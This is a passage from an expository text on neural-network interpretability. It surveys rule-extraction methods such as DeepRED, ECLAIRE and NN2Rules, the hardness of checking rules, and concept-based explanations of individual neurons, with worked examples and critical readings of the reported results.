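Rules for single units still contain literals such as "unit 12 is on", which don't help someone whose loan application a network has refused. To remove these literals, decompositional methods start with a rule for the output and replace each literal about a hidden unit with that unit's own rule, though each replacement can make the output rule longer. They work back through the layers until only inputs, such as income or debt, remain.

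### What substitution does to length and fidelity

Suppose a building has three floors, three rooms on each floor and three smoke sensors in each room. A network with three layers decides whether to evacuate. The first layer has one unit per room, and each unit is on when at least two of the room's sensors detect smoke. The second layer has one unit per floor, and each unit is on when at least two of the floor's room units are on. The third layer is a single output unit, which is on when at least two floor units are on. Thirteen copies of the rule "at least 2 of 3", one for each unit, describe this network exactly.

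In DNF, "at least 2 of 3" has three alternatives of two literals each. To describe the output in terms of rooms, we replace each literal with its own three alternatives. That gives 3 × 3² = 27 alternatives with four literals each. Replacing the rooms with sensors then gives 27 × 3⁴ = 2,187 alternatives with eight literals each.

Now suppose a program has extracted the unit rules and each is wrong 5% of the time. One wrong input changes a unit's answer only half the time, because it matters only if the other two inputs disagree. But any of the three inputs can be wrong, and the unit's own rule adds more errors. The figures in the table hold if errors are independent and each sensor is on half the time, independently of the others.

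| Output described in terms of | Alternatives | Literals in each | Fidelity if unit rules are 95% right | Fidelity if unit rules are 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floors | 3 | 2 | 95% | 99% |
| Rooms | 27 | 4 | 88.6% | 97.5% |
| Sensors | 2,187 | 8 | 81.2% | 95.5% |

Better software could not shorten the list of 2,187 alternatives, because no shorter list in DNF is equivalent to it. The list is long because it does not use the words "room" and "floor". A person can easily follow the 13 rules that use those words, but in most networks nobody knows what the hidden units stand for, which is why researchers make the substitution.

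### DeepRED

Zilke's *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks* presents DeepRED, a program that carries out this substitution with decision trees. It runs examples through the network, records the activations and learns a tree that predicts the output from the last hidden layer. The tree tests activations against thresholds, such as whether unit 3 is above 0.5. For each test, DeepRED learns another tree that predicts the result from the previous layer, and it repeats this until it reaches the inputs. It then merges the resulting rules and deletes contradictions and repetitions.

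DeepRED did best on a network that Zilke built by hand to detect whether an odd number of eight inputs are on. From 150 of the 256 possible cases, it extracted 128 rules of eight literals each, with 100% fidelity. No exact list in this form can be shorter. A tree that treated the network as a black box did no better than chance on new cases. Looking inside the network helped because each stage combines only two values, so DeepRED could learn a stage from four combinations.

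The results were very different for a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from other digits. It has 784 inputs and hidden layers of 10 and 5 units. In one run, DeepRED extracted 275,104 rules, and 24 hours were not enough to calculate their fidelity. In another, the rules had 120,426 literals and a fidelity of about 94%. The black-box tree reached about the same fidelity with eight literals.

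Across five networks, about 46% of DeepRED's runs ended early because they exceeded the memory or time limit. Every run that exceeded the memory limit did so while merging rules, as we would expect from the arithmetic of substitution.

Trees also add errors. A single unit can detect whether one input is larger than another, but a tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate this comparison with a series of thresholds. In one network that had learned such comparisons, DeepRED still reached a fidelity of about 93% with four rules and 12 literals, while a comparable black-box result needed 265 literals to reach 92%. But the four rules left out one of the three conditions used to generate the data, a comparison of three inputs.

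DeepRED produces rules for the intermediate stages but discards them after merging. Zilke suggests keeping them as brackets in the final rules, to show which conditions the network combines first. In the smoke example, the brackets would preserve the rooms and floors even if nobody had named them. Zilke expects this to make the rules longer, because the program could delete fewer repetitions.

### ECLAIRE

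*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces ECLAIRE, a method that avoids the multiplication of rules. For each hidden layer, it learns rules that lead from that layer's activations directly to the network's answer. It then learns rules that predict from the inputs whether each of those rules' conditions, taken as a whole, is met. It pools the resulting rules from all layers and takes a majority vote among those that apply.

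Suppose a condition has four literals, and describing each in terms of the inputs takes ten alternatives. Substituting these descriptions one literal at a time gives 10⁴ = 10,000 alternatives. ECLAIRE instead describes the condition as a whole, so if ten alternatives are enough for that, it adds only ten. Its running time therefore grows roughly with the cube of the number of examples and in proportion to the number of layers.

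Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with an updated variant of DeepRED and a black-box tree. Each cell in the table gives the average number of rules, the fidelity and the running time. In the "exactly one" task, the input is ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the answer is yes if exactly one of the first two is above 0.5.

| Task | Hidden layers | DeepRED variant | ECLAIRE | Black-box tree |
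|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 3 | 9,150; 88.1%; 391 s | 87; 91.4%; 4 s | 1; 53.0%; 0.2 s |
| Breast cancer type | 2 | 4,141; 92.3%; 329 s | 48; 94.7%; 61 s | 22; 93.0%; 21 s |
| Gamma rays | 3 | 5,143; 81.0%; 708 s | 396; 87.4%; 58 s | 58; 85.4%; 3 s |
| Particle detection | 5 | 263; 86.4%; 3,983 s | 1,485; 94.6%; 2,931 s | 151; 94.1%; 87 s |
| 26 letters | 2 | 16,203; 4.1%; 2,849 s | 1,219; 55.7%; 473 s | 468; 60.3%; 5 s |

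ECLAIRE had higher fidelity than the DeepRED variant on all five tasks and usually needed far fewer rules, although for particle detection the variant finished in time only with settings that cut its trees severely. ECLAIRE was far better than the black-box tree only on "exactly one", where neither of the two relevant numbers is informative without the other. Elsewhere it gained at most about two percentage points while using two to ten times as many rules, and on letters it did worse. Access to the hidden layers therefore helped mainly where the answer depended on a combination that the black-box tree could not find.

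ECLAIRE also doesn't relate one hidden layer to the next, as a decompositional method can, so a reader learns which inputs go with an answer but not how the network gets from one to the other. Because ECLAIRE chooses its answer by a vote among the rules that apply, a person would have to check all 1,485 rules to find out which ones count.

### An exact list of rules

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) extracts rules that agree with the network on every possible input. The inputs must be categories, such as "red" or "yellow", so numbers have to be sorted into ranges first. The method avoids the loss that comes from treating units as on or off, because it keeps a unit's formula along with the conditions under which the formula applies.

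Their example is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. The colour is red or yellow, and the size is small, medium or big. Let R be 1 for a red tomato and L be 1 for a medium or big one, and let both be 0 otherwise. The two hidden units then simplify to

unit 1 = max(0, 3R + L − 3)

unit 2 = max(0, R + L − 1)

and the network answers "ripe" if unit 1 + unit 2 is at least 1. If the tomato is yellow, both units are 0. If it is red, both are equal to L. The sum is therefore 2 for a red tomato that is medium or big, and 0 for any other. This gives two rules, "red and medium" and "red and big", which match the network in all six cases.

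Lal and Mithal applied the method to four networks with hidden layers of six and three units. They also made shorter lists by dropping every rule that no training example satisfied. The last two columns give the fidelity of the shorter lists, first on all test cases and then only on those the network got wrong.

| Network's task | Possible inputs | Rules, exact list | Rules, shorter list | Fidelity, all cases | Fidelity, network's mistakes |
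|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery places | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

So an exact description of nine hidden units can take thousands of rules. The list for income is about seven times as long as a list of all 1,793 distinct training examples with a positive answer. Some of this length comes from the method, which always considers the features in the same order and so splits some rules into several narrower ones.

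Shortening the list removed only 38 rules for nursery places and 19 for cars, yet the shorter lists match the network on barely half of its mistakes. The exact match rates are uncertain, because the percentages suggest that the network made only about 32 mistakes for nursery places and 13 for cars. But it makes sense that the loss is concentrated in the mistakes. A network is more likely to be wrong about inputs unlike any it was trained on, and the deleted rules cover those inputs. Explaining a mistake may therefore require a rule that looked unnecessary.

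### How hard it is to check a rule

Methods that learn rules from examples don't guarantee that a rule holds for every input. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that checking whether a rule does is co-NP-complete for networks with rectification. The result covers rules about ranges, such as "if input 1 is between 2 and 5, the output is at least 1", as well as M-of-N rules.

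A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. When the problem is checking a rule, the proof is essentially a counterexample, an input for which the rule is wrong. A "yes" answer may have no short proof. A problem is co-NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in co-NP, and co-NP-complete if it is also in co-NP. A program that could quickly check any rule on any network could therefore quickly solve every problem in co-NP. Nobody has found such a program, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

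Wurm's proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of statements such as "A or B or not C", and a solution sets each letter to true or false so that every statement is true. With 50 letters, there are more than 10¹⁵ possible settings. If the puzzle has a solution, the network's output reaches 1 for some input. Otherwise, it always stays below 1. Checking the rule "the output is always below 1" therefore determines whether the puzzle has a solution.

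This result describes how the time needed can grow in the worst case, across all networks including ones built to be difficult. It doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to check. Once we know which units of a rectified network are on, its output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a program can check a rule separately for each pattern of on and off. Nine hidden units have at most 512 patterns, few enough to check one by one. A hundred units can have about 10³⁰, so the program has to exclude most of them without examining each one, and whether it can do this depends on the network.

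The result also doesn't rule out establishing a rule with less than certainty. If a rule holds for 1,000 random inputs, we can be 95% confident that it fails for less than about 0.3% of inputs drawn in the same way. That may be enough to describe the network in general, but not to show that a dangerous output never occurs.

Wurm also proves that, regardless of computing power, no finite set of rules of these kinds can determine the exact numerical output of a rectified network for every input, unless the output is always the same. Such rules link a range of inputs to a range of outputs, so they can't express "the output is twice the input". Within a region where the same rules apply, the network could always behave slightly differently without breaking any of them. This limit matters less for most extracted rules, which describe only yes-or-no decisions.

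### Exact translations into trees and logic

Researchers can translate a network's own operations, so that the result is correct by construction, instead of extracting rules and then checking them. Seidel and Borghoff (2025) do this with decision trees in *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*. They record the activations for a given input, layer by layer, as a path, then combine the paths for different inputs into one tree with a level for each hidden layer.

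Unlike ECLAIRE's pooled rules, this tree preserves the order of the network's steps, and it is meant to match the network without loss. The tree is likely to be large, because each additional unit in a layer doubles the number of joint on-off states. Tracing the inputs behind an activation may help someone work out what a unit responds to, but it doesn't provide a name for it. Seidel and Borghoff built a prototype that also handles convolutional networks, and they present it as a proof of concept. They acknowledge that people usually can't understand the decision paths of deep networks taken together.

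Another approach is to train a network whose units are already logical operations. Łukasiewicz logic, named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, suits this purpose because its statements can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1:

not A = 1 − A

A or B = min(1, A + B)

A and B = max(0, A + B − 1)

These are sums with weights of 1 or −1, cut off at 0 or 1, so suitable units compute them directly. The lamp network that counts switches happens to have the right weights. Its second unit is "A and B", and its first unit minus its second is "A or B". Its output is exactly

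(A or B) and not (A and B)

even when the switches are dimmers. The other lamp network, with one unit for each way in which a single switch can be up, is exactly

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two formulas are equivalent in ordinary logic but not in Łukasiewicz logic. With both dimmers at 0.5, the first formula has the value 1 and the second has the value 0, the same values the two networks give. The formulas therefore capture a difference that rules about switches being up or down miss.

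This exactness depends on whole-number weights. No formula built from these operations can reproduce a unit that multiplies its input by 0.37, so the training has to push the weights towards whole numbers, or someone has to round them afterwards. The formula then has 100% fidelity to the adjusted network, but not necessarily to the original. Other kinds of retraining have the same drawback. The formulas are also not always short. A unit that computes A + B + C − 1, cut off at 0 and 1, is "((A and B) or C) and (A or B)", and units with more inputs can need much longer formulas. Readers can understand the letters only as well as they understand the inputs the letters stand for. The lamp networks have two hidden units each, so they illustrate the principle but don't show that it works on a useful scale.

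### Rules from a single layer of a language model

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, give up exactness and don't substitute through the layers at all. They choose one layer and look for units that distinguish a class, such as sad messages, from the others. For each unit, they pick the threshold with the highest purity:

purity = share of the class at or above the threshold + share of other inputs below it

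A unit that makes no distinction has a purity of 1, and one that distinguishes perfectly has a purity of 2. Geng and colleagues keep the best units for each class and record which of them are on for each example. Each pattern that occurs becomes an alternative in DNF, and a decision tree learner then condenses the list.

On the gamma-ray task, with a network of the same design as ECLAIRE's, NEUROLOGIC produced six alternatives with a fidelity of 90.8%, while ECLAIRE produced 392 rules with 87.4%. NEUROLOGIC's advantage over CGXplain, a later method by two of ECLAIRE's three authors, is less clear. Geng and colleagues report an average of 3.6 literals per alternative for NEUROLOGIC and 11.6 for CGXplain. But their figures for ECLAIRE match the total number of literals in its lists, and their figure for CGXplain is probably a total too. If so, CGXplain's whole list for gamma rays has about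 12 literals, compared with about 22 in NEUROLOGIC's.

The main demonstration used DistilBERT, a language model with six layers and about 66 million weights, fine-tuned to sort Twitter posts into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Rules based on the sixth layer classified 80.58% of the posts correctly, compared with 80.59% for the model itself. The rules contained 114 alternatives in total, with four to six literals each on average.

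That is a much larger network than the others in this section, but the two percentages measure accuracy, not fidelity. If the rules and the model made their mistakes on different posts, they could disagree on almost 39% of the posts. The rules also start from a layer where the network has already done most of its processing. Rules based on the first layer were right only 39% of the time, and those based on the third were right 63% of the time.

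The literals refer to units, so Geng and colleagues had to connect them to words. They masked a word in a given position, such as "sad" at the end of a post, and checked whether an active rule stopped applying. This is better evidence than co-occurrence because they changed the input. The strongest rule for sadness in the first layer depended mostly on words like "the" and "of", while the strongest one in the sixth depended on words like "sad", "lost", "depression" and "nightmare".

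Translating the rules into words made them meaningful but much less reliable. Geng and colleagues measured how well the word-based rules identified sad posts with the F1 score, which combines the share of sad posts found with the share of flagged posts that are sad. The rules scored 0.499 out of 1, compared with 0.297 for an ordinary dictionary of emotional words. This score is not directly comparable with the 80.58%, because it covers only sadness and the 80.58% covers all four emotions. Still, the accurate rules are about unnamed units, and the rules a person can read miss many sad posts, flag many that aren't sad, or both.

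## Describing a neuron by a formula of human concepts

When Geng and colleagues translated rules about a language model's units into words, the rules became readable but much less reliable. Other methods start with pictures or sentences in which people have already marked concepts such as "water" or "bed", and search for the combination of concepts that best matches when a unit is active. A typical result is "water or river, but not blue". Its terms are familiar, but unlike a rule over the unit's own inputs, it doesn't mention the weights or earlier units that produce the activation.

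The simplest of these methods, network dissection (Bau et al., 2017), gives each unit the single concept that best matches it. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended the method to formulas that combine several concepts.

### How the search works

Mu and Andreas's main example is a network that recognises types of scene, such as a street or a swimming hole. They explained the 512 units in its last convolutional layer, using pictures in which people had outlined and named 1,105 concepts (scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours). Here, all positions that share a set of weights count as one unit, so a unit has a map of activations for each picture instead of a single number. The procedure for one unit has four steps:

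1. Enlarge the unit's maps to the size of the pictures and find the highest 0.5% of its activations. The unit counts as active at those pixels and nowhere else.
2. Compare the active pixels with the pixels of each concept, and keep the ten concepts that overlap best.
3. Extend each of the ten with every other concept, joined by "and", "or" or "and not". Score the results and keep the best ten.
4. Repeat the third step until the formulas reach a maximum length, then return the one with the highest score.

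This is a beam search, which saves time by keeping only a few candidates at each step. The overlap score, usually called intersection over union, is

overlap score = pixels where the unit is active and the formula is true ÷ pixels where at least one of these holds

Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, a formula is true on 120, and the two overlap on 60. The unit is active or the formula is true, or both, on 100 + 120 − 60 = 160 pixels, so the score is 60/160 = 0.375.

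Fidelity would be a poor measure here because a formula that is never true can score highly, as the rule "it is never a 3" did for handwritten digits. If the pictures have 20,000 pixels in total, such a formula has a fidelity of 99.5%, the same as the formula in the example. Its overlap score is 0, because the score doesn't count pixels where the unit is inactive and the formula is false.

### Longer formulas

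The average score rose from 0.059 with single concepts, as in network dissection, to 0.099 with up to ten. One unit scored 0.05 with the single label "bullring", 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula lists eight places, including a pitch, a tennis court and a baseball stadium, and excludes football fields and railings. Mu and Andreas summarise it as sports fields other than football fields. This summary is easier to understand than the formula, but it also covers places the formula doesn't list, so it would need its own test.

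An average of 0.099 is a large improvement on 0.059 but still low. If a unit and its formula cover equally many pixels, a score of 0.099 means that the formula covers only about 18% of the unit's pixels. Mu and Andreas suggest that the unexplained activity may come from noise, the units' errors, or concepts missing from the list.

Adding a concept that has little to do with the rest of the formula can also raise the score. A concept added with "or" does so if the ratio of active to inactive pixels it adds is higher than the current score. At a score of 0.059, the unit needs to be active on only 6% of the added pixels. That is more than ten times the 0.5% expected by chance, so the concept is not arbitrary, but the unit may be inactive on the other 94%.

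To see whether the formulas made sense, Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 88 units (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 40 (31%) were polysemantic. The 88 fell into three groups:

- 50 had formulas whose words were clearly related, such as words for towers or bathrooms;
- 28 seemed to detect something coherent that the words did not express;
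- 10 detected a narrower version of a concept, such as water that isn't blue.

One formula in the second group is "cradle or autobus or fire escape". According to Mu and Andreas, the unit detects vertical rails, but the list had no term for them. Every word in the formula is familiar, but a reader who sees only the formula would probably not think of rails. Without this group, the formulas made sense on their own for 60 of the 128 units, or 47%.

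### Using formulas to change a prediction

If a formula describes something that matters to the network, it should suggest how to change the network's answer. Mu and Andreas tested this with "copy-paste" examples, which are inputs they edited by hand. The units they studied are in the last layer before the output, so the weight between a unit and a type of scene shows how strongly the unit counts for or against that scene.

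One unit that contributed to the answer "swimming hole" had a formula meaning "water that isn't blue". When Mu and Andreas made the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, the network's answer changed to "grotto". Several other networks trained on the same pictures made the same mistake, which suggests the bias came from the training data. Another unit contributed to the answer "clean room" and also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room", but only in the network they had studied.

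Mu and Andreas did the same with a network that classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The concepts were mostly words and parts of speech. One unit was active mainly when the second sentence contained "nobody", and its activity counted towards "contradicts". In one example, the first sentence described three women preparing a meal in a kitchen. When the second sentence was "The ladies are cooking", the network correctly classified it as implied by the first. When they changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network classified it as a contradiction, although the first sentence now left it open.

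These tests are better evidence than overlap, but Mu and Andreas chose the examples and give no overall success rate. Pasting in an igloo also changes many units at once, so the new answer doesn't show that the unit with the formula was responsible. One could test this by pasting in the igloo while holding that unit at its previous activation. Mu and Andreas warn against treating the formulas as causal proof.

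The sentence network also shows that a unit can be easy to describe because it has learned something crude. In the scene network, accuracy tended to be higher when units with higher overlap scores were active (a correlation of 0.31 between score and accuracy). In the sentence network, accuracy tended to be lower when such units were active (a correlation of −0.60). A unit in the sentence network that a few words can describe well is probably relying on a shortcut, since those words rarely determine whether one sentence follows from another.

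### Whether a better search would help

Beam search can miss the best formula, because a concept that scores poorly alone may be useful in combination. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) measures how often this happens. For each partial formula, their program calculates limits on the score that its extensions could reach. It discards a partial formula only if the upper limit is too low to win, so it is certain to find the best formula of a given length.

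They compared the two searches on formulas of up to three concepts. The scores in the table are averages over the units for which the searches gave different formulas.

| Network | Units with a different formula | Score, beam search | Score, best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Beam search often returns the wrong formula, but this explains very little of the low scores. The guaranteed search is also slow, taking about 96 minutes per unit compared with two minutes for the team's faster beam search.

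The differences can still mislead a reader. For one unit, beam search found "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room". This suggests that the unit doesn't respond to ball pits in dining rooms, but the collection has no picture of a ball pit in a dining room to support that. The guaranteed search found "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit", which avoids this unsupported claim and has the same score because the two formulas agree on every available picture.

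### Activations below the top 0.5%

A formula found this way describes only a unit's highest activations, but the lower ones also affect the network's decisions. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much. They set each unit of ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, to 0 in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and its loss, the error measure used in training, changed for every photograph. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the photographs that activated the unit most.

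| Photographs included, highest activations first | Share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

Each photograph in the top 0.2% therefore matters seven or eight times as much as an average one, but these photographs are so few that they account for almost none of the total effect. These percentages are averages over all layers. Even in the last group of layers, the top 10% of photographs account for only 39% of the effect.

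La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco extended the formulas to lower activations in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023). They used a clustering program to divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searched for a formula of up to three concepts for each range. The table gives results for a scene network like Mu and Andreas's. A range is unspecialised if its formula is one of a few very general ones, such as "black or blue or grey".

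| Range of activations | Overlap score | Unspecialised | Similarity after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.27 | 93% | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.15 | 37% | 0.68 |
| Third | 0.12 | 1% | 0.62 |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0% | 0.53 |
| Highest | 0.09 | 0% | 0.58 |

The general formulas also appeared in every range when La Rosa and colleagues applied the method to untrained networks, so they are what the search returns when activations are random. Yet the lowest activation range has by far the highest overlap score. This is possible because the score depends on how much of the picture the patterns cover. Two unrelated patterns have a chance score of 0.33 if each covers half of the pixels, but about 0.0025 if each covers 0.5%. A score of 0.09 for high activations can therefore mean more than 0.27 for low ones, and scores are hard to interpret without a comparison such as an untrained network.

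The last column comes from a test of whether the named concept is enough to produce the activation. La Rosa and colleagues hid everything in a picture except the area where the formula was true, then compared the unit's activations with those for the full picture. A similarity of 1 would mean that the two had the same pattern. A moderately high similarity is not good evidence for a formula either, because the similarity was 0.64 in the lowest range, where almost all the formulas are uninformative, and 0.58 in the highest.

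A unit's concept sometimes narrows in the higher ranges. One unit responded to streets in every range, but in more specific settings as its activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and judged about 85% to be polysemantic over the five ranges. Mu and Andreas had found 31% when they looked only at the highest activations. Both figures rest on personal judgement, and having five formulas gives a unit more chances to seem polysemantic, but the difference is large. For most units, then, a reader can't infer what a lower activation means from a coherent formula for the highest activations.

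### Weighted sums of concepts

Five ranges with three concepts each make 15 concepts per unit. Oikarinen and Weng object that these interact in complicated ways and that the result is hard to understand. They propose describing a unit by a weighted sum:

predicted activation = weight 1 × probability of concept 1 + weight 2 × probability of concept 2 + …

For one unit, the weighted sum begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The unit also responds more weakly to dogs and similar animals. The formula "snow or dog" would lose this difference, which a weighted sum can preserve by giving dogs a smaller weight.

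To find the weights, Oikarinen and Weng need the probability that each concept is present in each picture. They get these probabilities from people's labels or from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text matches a picture. Their program then fits the unit's activations with as few concepts as it can, adding them one at a time until it reaches ten or another would improve the fit too little.

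They tested the descriptions on new pictures. A second SigLIP model estimated which concepts were present, and the sum predicted the activation. One measure of success is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The other, the ablation score, shows whether the predictions can replace the unit. It is 1 if replacing the unit's activations with the predicted ones leaves the network's loss unchanged on every picture, and 0 if this is as disruptive as replacing them with their average. These are the results for a late layer of ResNet-50, where CLIP-Dissect is an earlier method that also gives each unit a single label:

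| Description | Correlation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Weighted sum, people's labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Weighted sum, SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |

The weighted sums clearly describe units better than single labels do, but still not well. A correlation of 0.38 means the best descriptions account for about 14% of the variation in a typical unit's activation. An ablation score of 0.073 means they prevent only about 7% of the disruption caused by using the average. Oikarinen and Weng compare their sums only with single-term descriptions, so the comparison doesn't show that sums are better than logical formulas or than the five ranges they criticise.

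Weighted sums also can't express some combinations of concepts that formulas can, because each concept adds the same amount whatever else is in the picture. For example, no weights can express "exactly one of A and B", because if A and B each raise the sum on their own, they raise it further together. Weights can't express "water but not blue" either, if blue matters only where there is water. These fixed contributions make sums easier to read, since a reader can consider each term separately.

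### Labels from a large hierarchy of classes

In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) used a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia so that people wouldn't have to choose a short list of concepts in advance. They combined it with concept induction, which looks for a description that fits one set of examples but not another. For each unit, the first set contains pictures that activate it and the second contains pictures that don't. Sarker and colleagues used the same kind of search to produce their descriptions of warehouses.

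The program ranks descriptions by coverage:

coverage = (activating pictures that fit the description + other pictures that don't fit it) ÷ all pictures in the two sets

Coverage measures how well the description fits the chosen pictures, so it depends on how the researchers choose them. In a replication with a different network and dataset, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, 2026) put pictures in the first set if they activated the unit to at least 80% of its highest activation, and in the second if they activated it to at most 20%. Pictures in between don't affect the coverage.

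The choice of sets can also change the description. In *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues tried three ways of dividing the pictures for each unit. For one unit, the first division gave 15 concepts, including "table", "floor", "lamp" and "window". The list from the third also included "curtain" and "cushion". Both lists suggest a furnished room, but neither contains a term for one.

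The method's main strength is that it checks labels on pictures that were not used to find them. For each label, Sen Sarma and colleagues collected up to 100 pictures from Google Images. They set aside 20% of the pictures and confirmed the label if at least 80% of the others activated the unit. They then used the set-aside pictures to test whether pictures for the label activated the unit more strongly than pictures for other labels. Of 64 units, 32 had confirmed labels, and 29 of these also passed the second test. An earlier study of another network had confirmed 19 labels.

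A unit with a confirmed label may still respond to other things. The table shows two units that passed both tests. The last column gives the chance that a picture contains the concept when the unit is active, assuming that the concept appears in one picture in ten.

| Label | Pictures for the label that activate the unit | Other pictures that activate the unit | Chance that the concept is present |
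|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 95% | 23% | about 32% |
| Fence | 100% | 79% | about 12% |

Knowing that the "fence" unit is active is therefore almost no help in telling whether a picture contains a fence. "Active" seems to mean any activation above 0 here, because the median activation for other pictures is 0 whenever fewer than half of them count as activating the unit. The labels would probably be more reliable at a higher threshold. An earlier paper on the method, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), is unclear about what counts as active. It reports that 91% of the pictures for "crosswalk" activated a unit at 8.72 or more, but gives their median activation as 4.13, and these figures can't both be correct.

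In the replication, six units had the label "snowy mountain", which is also one of the ten scene types the network recognises. A rule such as "snowy mountain and snowy mountain, but not snowy mountain" would be useless to a reader, even if all three labels had passed the tests. Pictures from a search engine are also an uncertain standard. Dalal and colleagues report that a search for "edifice" returned pictures of a watch with that name.

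### The choice of concepts

All these descriptions depend on the available vocabulary. Even the hierarchy of two million classes is less complete than it seems, because the program can connect a picture to it only through objects that people have labelled. For example, a class for rails doesn't help if nobody labelled the rails in the pictures.

In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) replaced outlines drawn by people with outlines from a model that can outline any object the user names. For a scene network, the overlap scores were about as good as with people's outlines. But in the highest of five activation ranges, the two versions shared only 56% of their labels. Some differences were minor, such as "CD player" and "video player". Others arose because neither version's list had a suitable term.

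If the list lacks a concept that a unit seems to respond to, the user can add it. One unit seemed to respond to shop windows, but the list had no such concept, so the search returned "trade name" and similar labels. After the user added the missing terms, the search chose them and the score rose. The search keeps a new term only if it raises the score, so a new term can't replace a better one. But a term can raise the score by chance, so the final formula needs a test on new pictures.

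The choice of pictures matters as much as the choice of words. La Rosa and Gilpin also studied a network that recognises bird species. When they searched for formulas using pictures of ordinary scenes, one of the best matches for high activations was "pool table", with an overlap score of 0.328. That is several times the averages for high activations in scene networks, although pool tables have nothing to do with recognising birds. The unit may well respond to pool tables in those pictures, but that doesn't help explain how the network identifies a bird.

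In a survey, 100 people rated the concepts' relevance to the bird network's task from 1 to 5. The formulas based on scenes averaged 1.51, and those based on bird pictures and a bird vocabulary averaged 4.30. People can evidently recognise irrelevant concepts, but the participants only rated whether the terms seemed suitable and didn't try to predict a unit's activation.

Failing to find a formula that includes a concept is also weak evidence that the network lacks that concept. The concept may not be on the list, or no single unit may match it well. As Mu and Andreas point out, a search that looks at one unit at a time cannot find concepts that the network spreads over several.

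## Groups of units that are active together

If a network spreads a concept over several units, people must identify those units before they can name or test the group. A layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million pairs and far more groups of three or more, so nobody can examine them all. Researchers narrow the choice by looking for units that "act together", a phrase with several meanings.

### Three senses of acting together

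Two units are co-active if they tend to be active on the same inputs. They are connected if one passes its activation to the other, directly or through other units. They have a joint effect if removing both changes the network's output.

A pair of units can meet one of these conditions without the others. A unit with a strong negative weight into another unit turns that unit off, so the two are connected but never active together. Co-activation can also suggest an effect that doesn't exist. In the training examples for the freezer alarm, the light was on exactly when the door was open, but the door has a weight of 0 in the network.

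Even if two units do have a joint effect, they can combine in different ways. The interaction effect measures this:

interaction effect = drop in output from removing both − drop from removing the first − drop from removing the second

Suppose units X and Y are always both 1 or both 0, and the output is 1 when they are 1 and 0 when they are 0. At least three networks fit this description. The table shows how far the output of each network falls from 1 when someone removes a unit by fixing it at 0.

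| Output | Remove X | Remove Y | Remove both | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(X, Y) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| max(0, X + Y − 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5X + 0.5Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the first network the units are redundant, because either is enough. In the second, both are necessary. In the third, each supplies half of the output regardless of the other. On ordinary inputs all three networks have the same activations and outputs, so no record of co-activation can distinguish them. Removing one unit at a time isn't enough either, since in the first network it would suggest that neither unit matters. An interaction effect of 0 doesn't show that both units matter. If the output were X, the drops would be 1, 0 and 1, and the interaction effect would again be 0.

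The result also depends on what we count as the output. In the lamp network that counts switches, the output is unit 1 minus twice unit 2, which is 0 when both switches are up. Removing unit 1 lowers the output by 2, removing unit 2 raises it by 2, and removing both leaves it unchanged, so the interaction effect is 0. The same holds for any two units that feed directly into a weighted sum. But if the output is only whether the lamp is lit, the interaction effect is +1, because removing unit 2 lights the lamp, while removing unit 1 or both units leaves it dark.

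### Rules about units that are active together

*What's in the Box?* (Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken, 2021) introduces ExplaiNN, a program that looks for units in neighbouring layers that are active together. It runs a set of inputs through a network and records which units are on, meaning their activation is above 0. It then looks for rules of the form X → Y, where X is a set of units in one layer and Y is a set in another. The rule means that when the units in X are on, those in Y usually are too.

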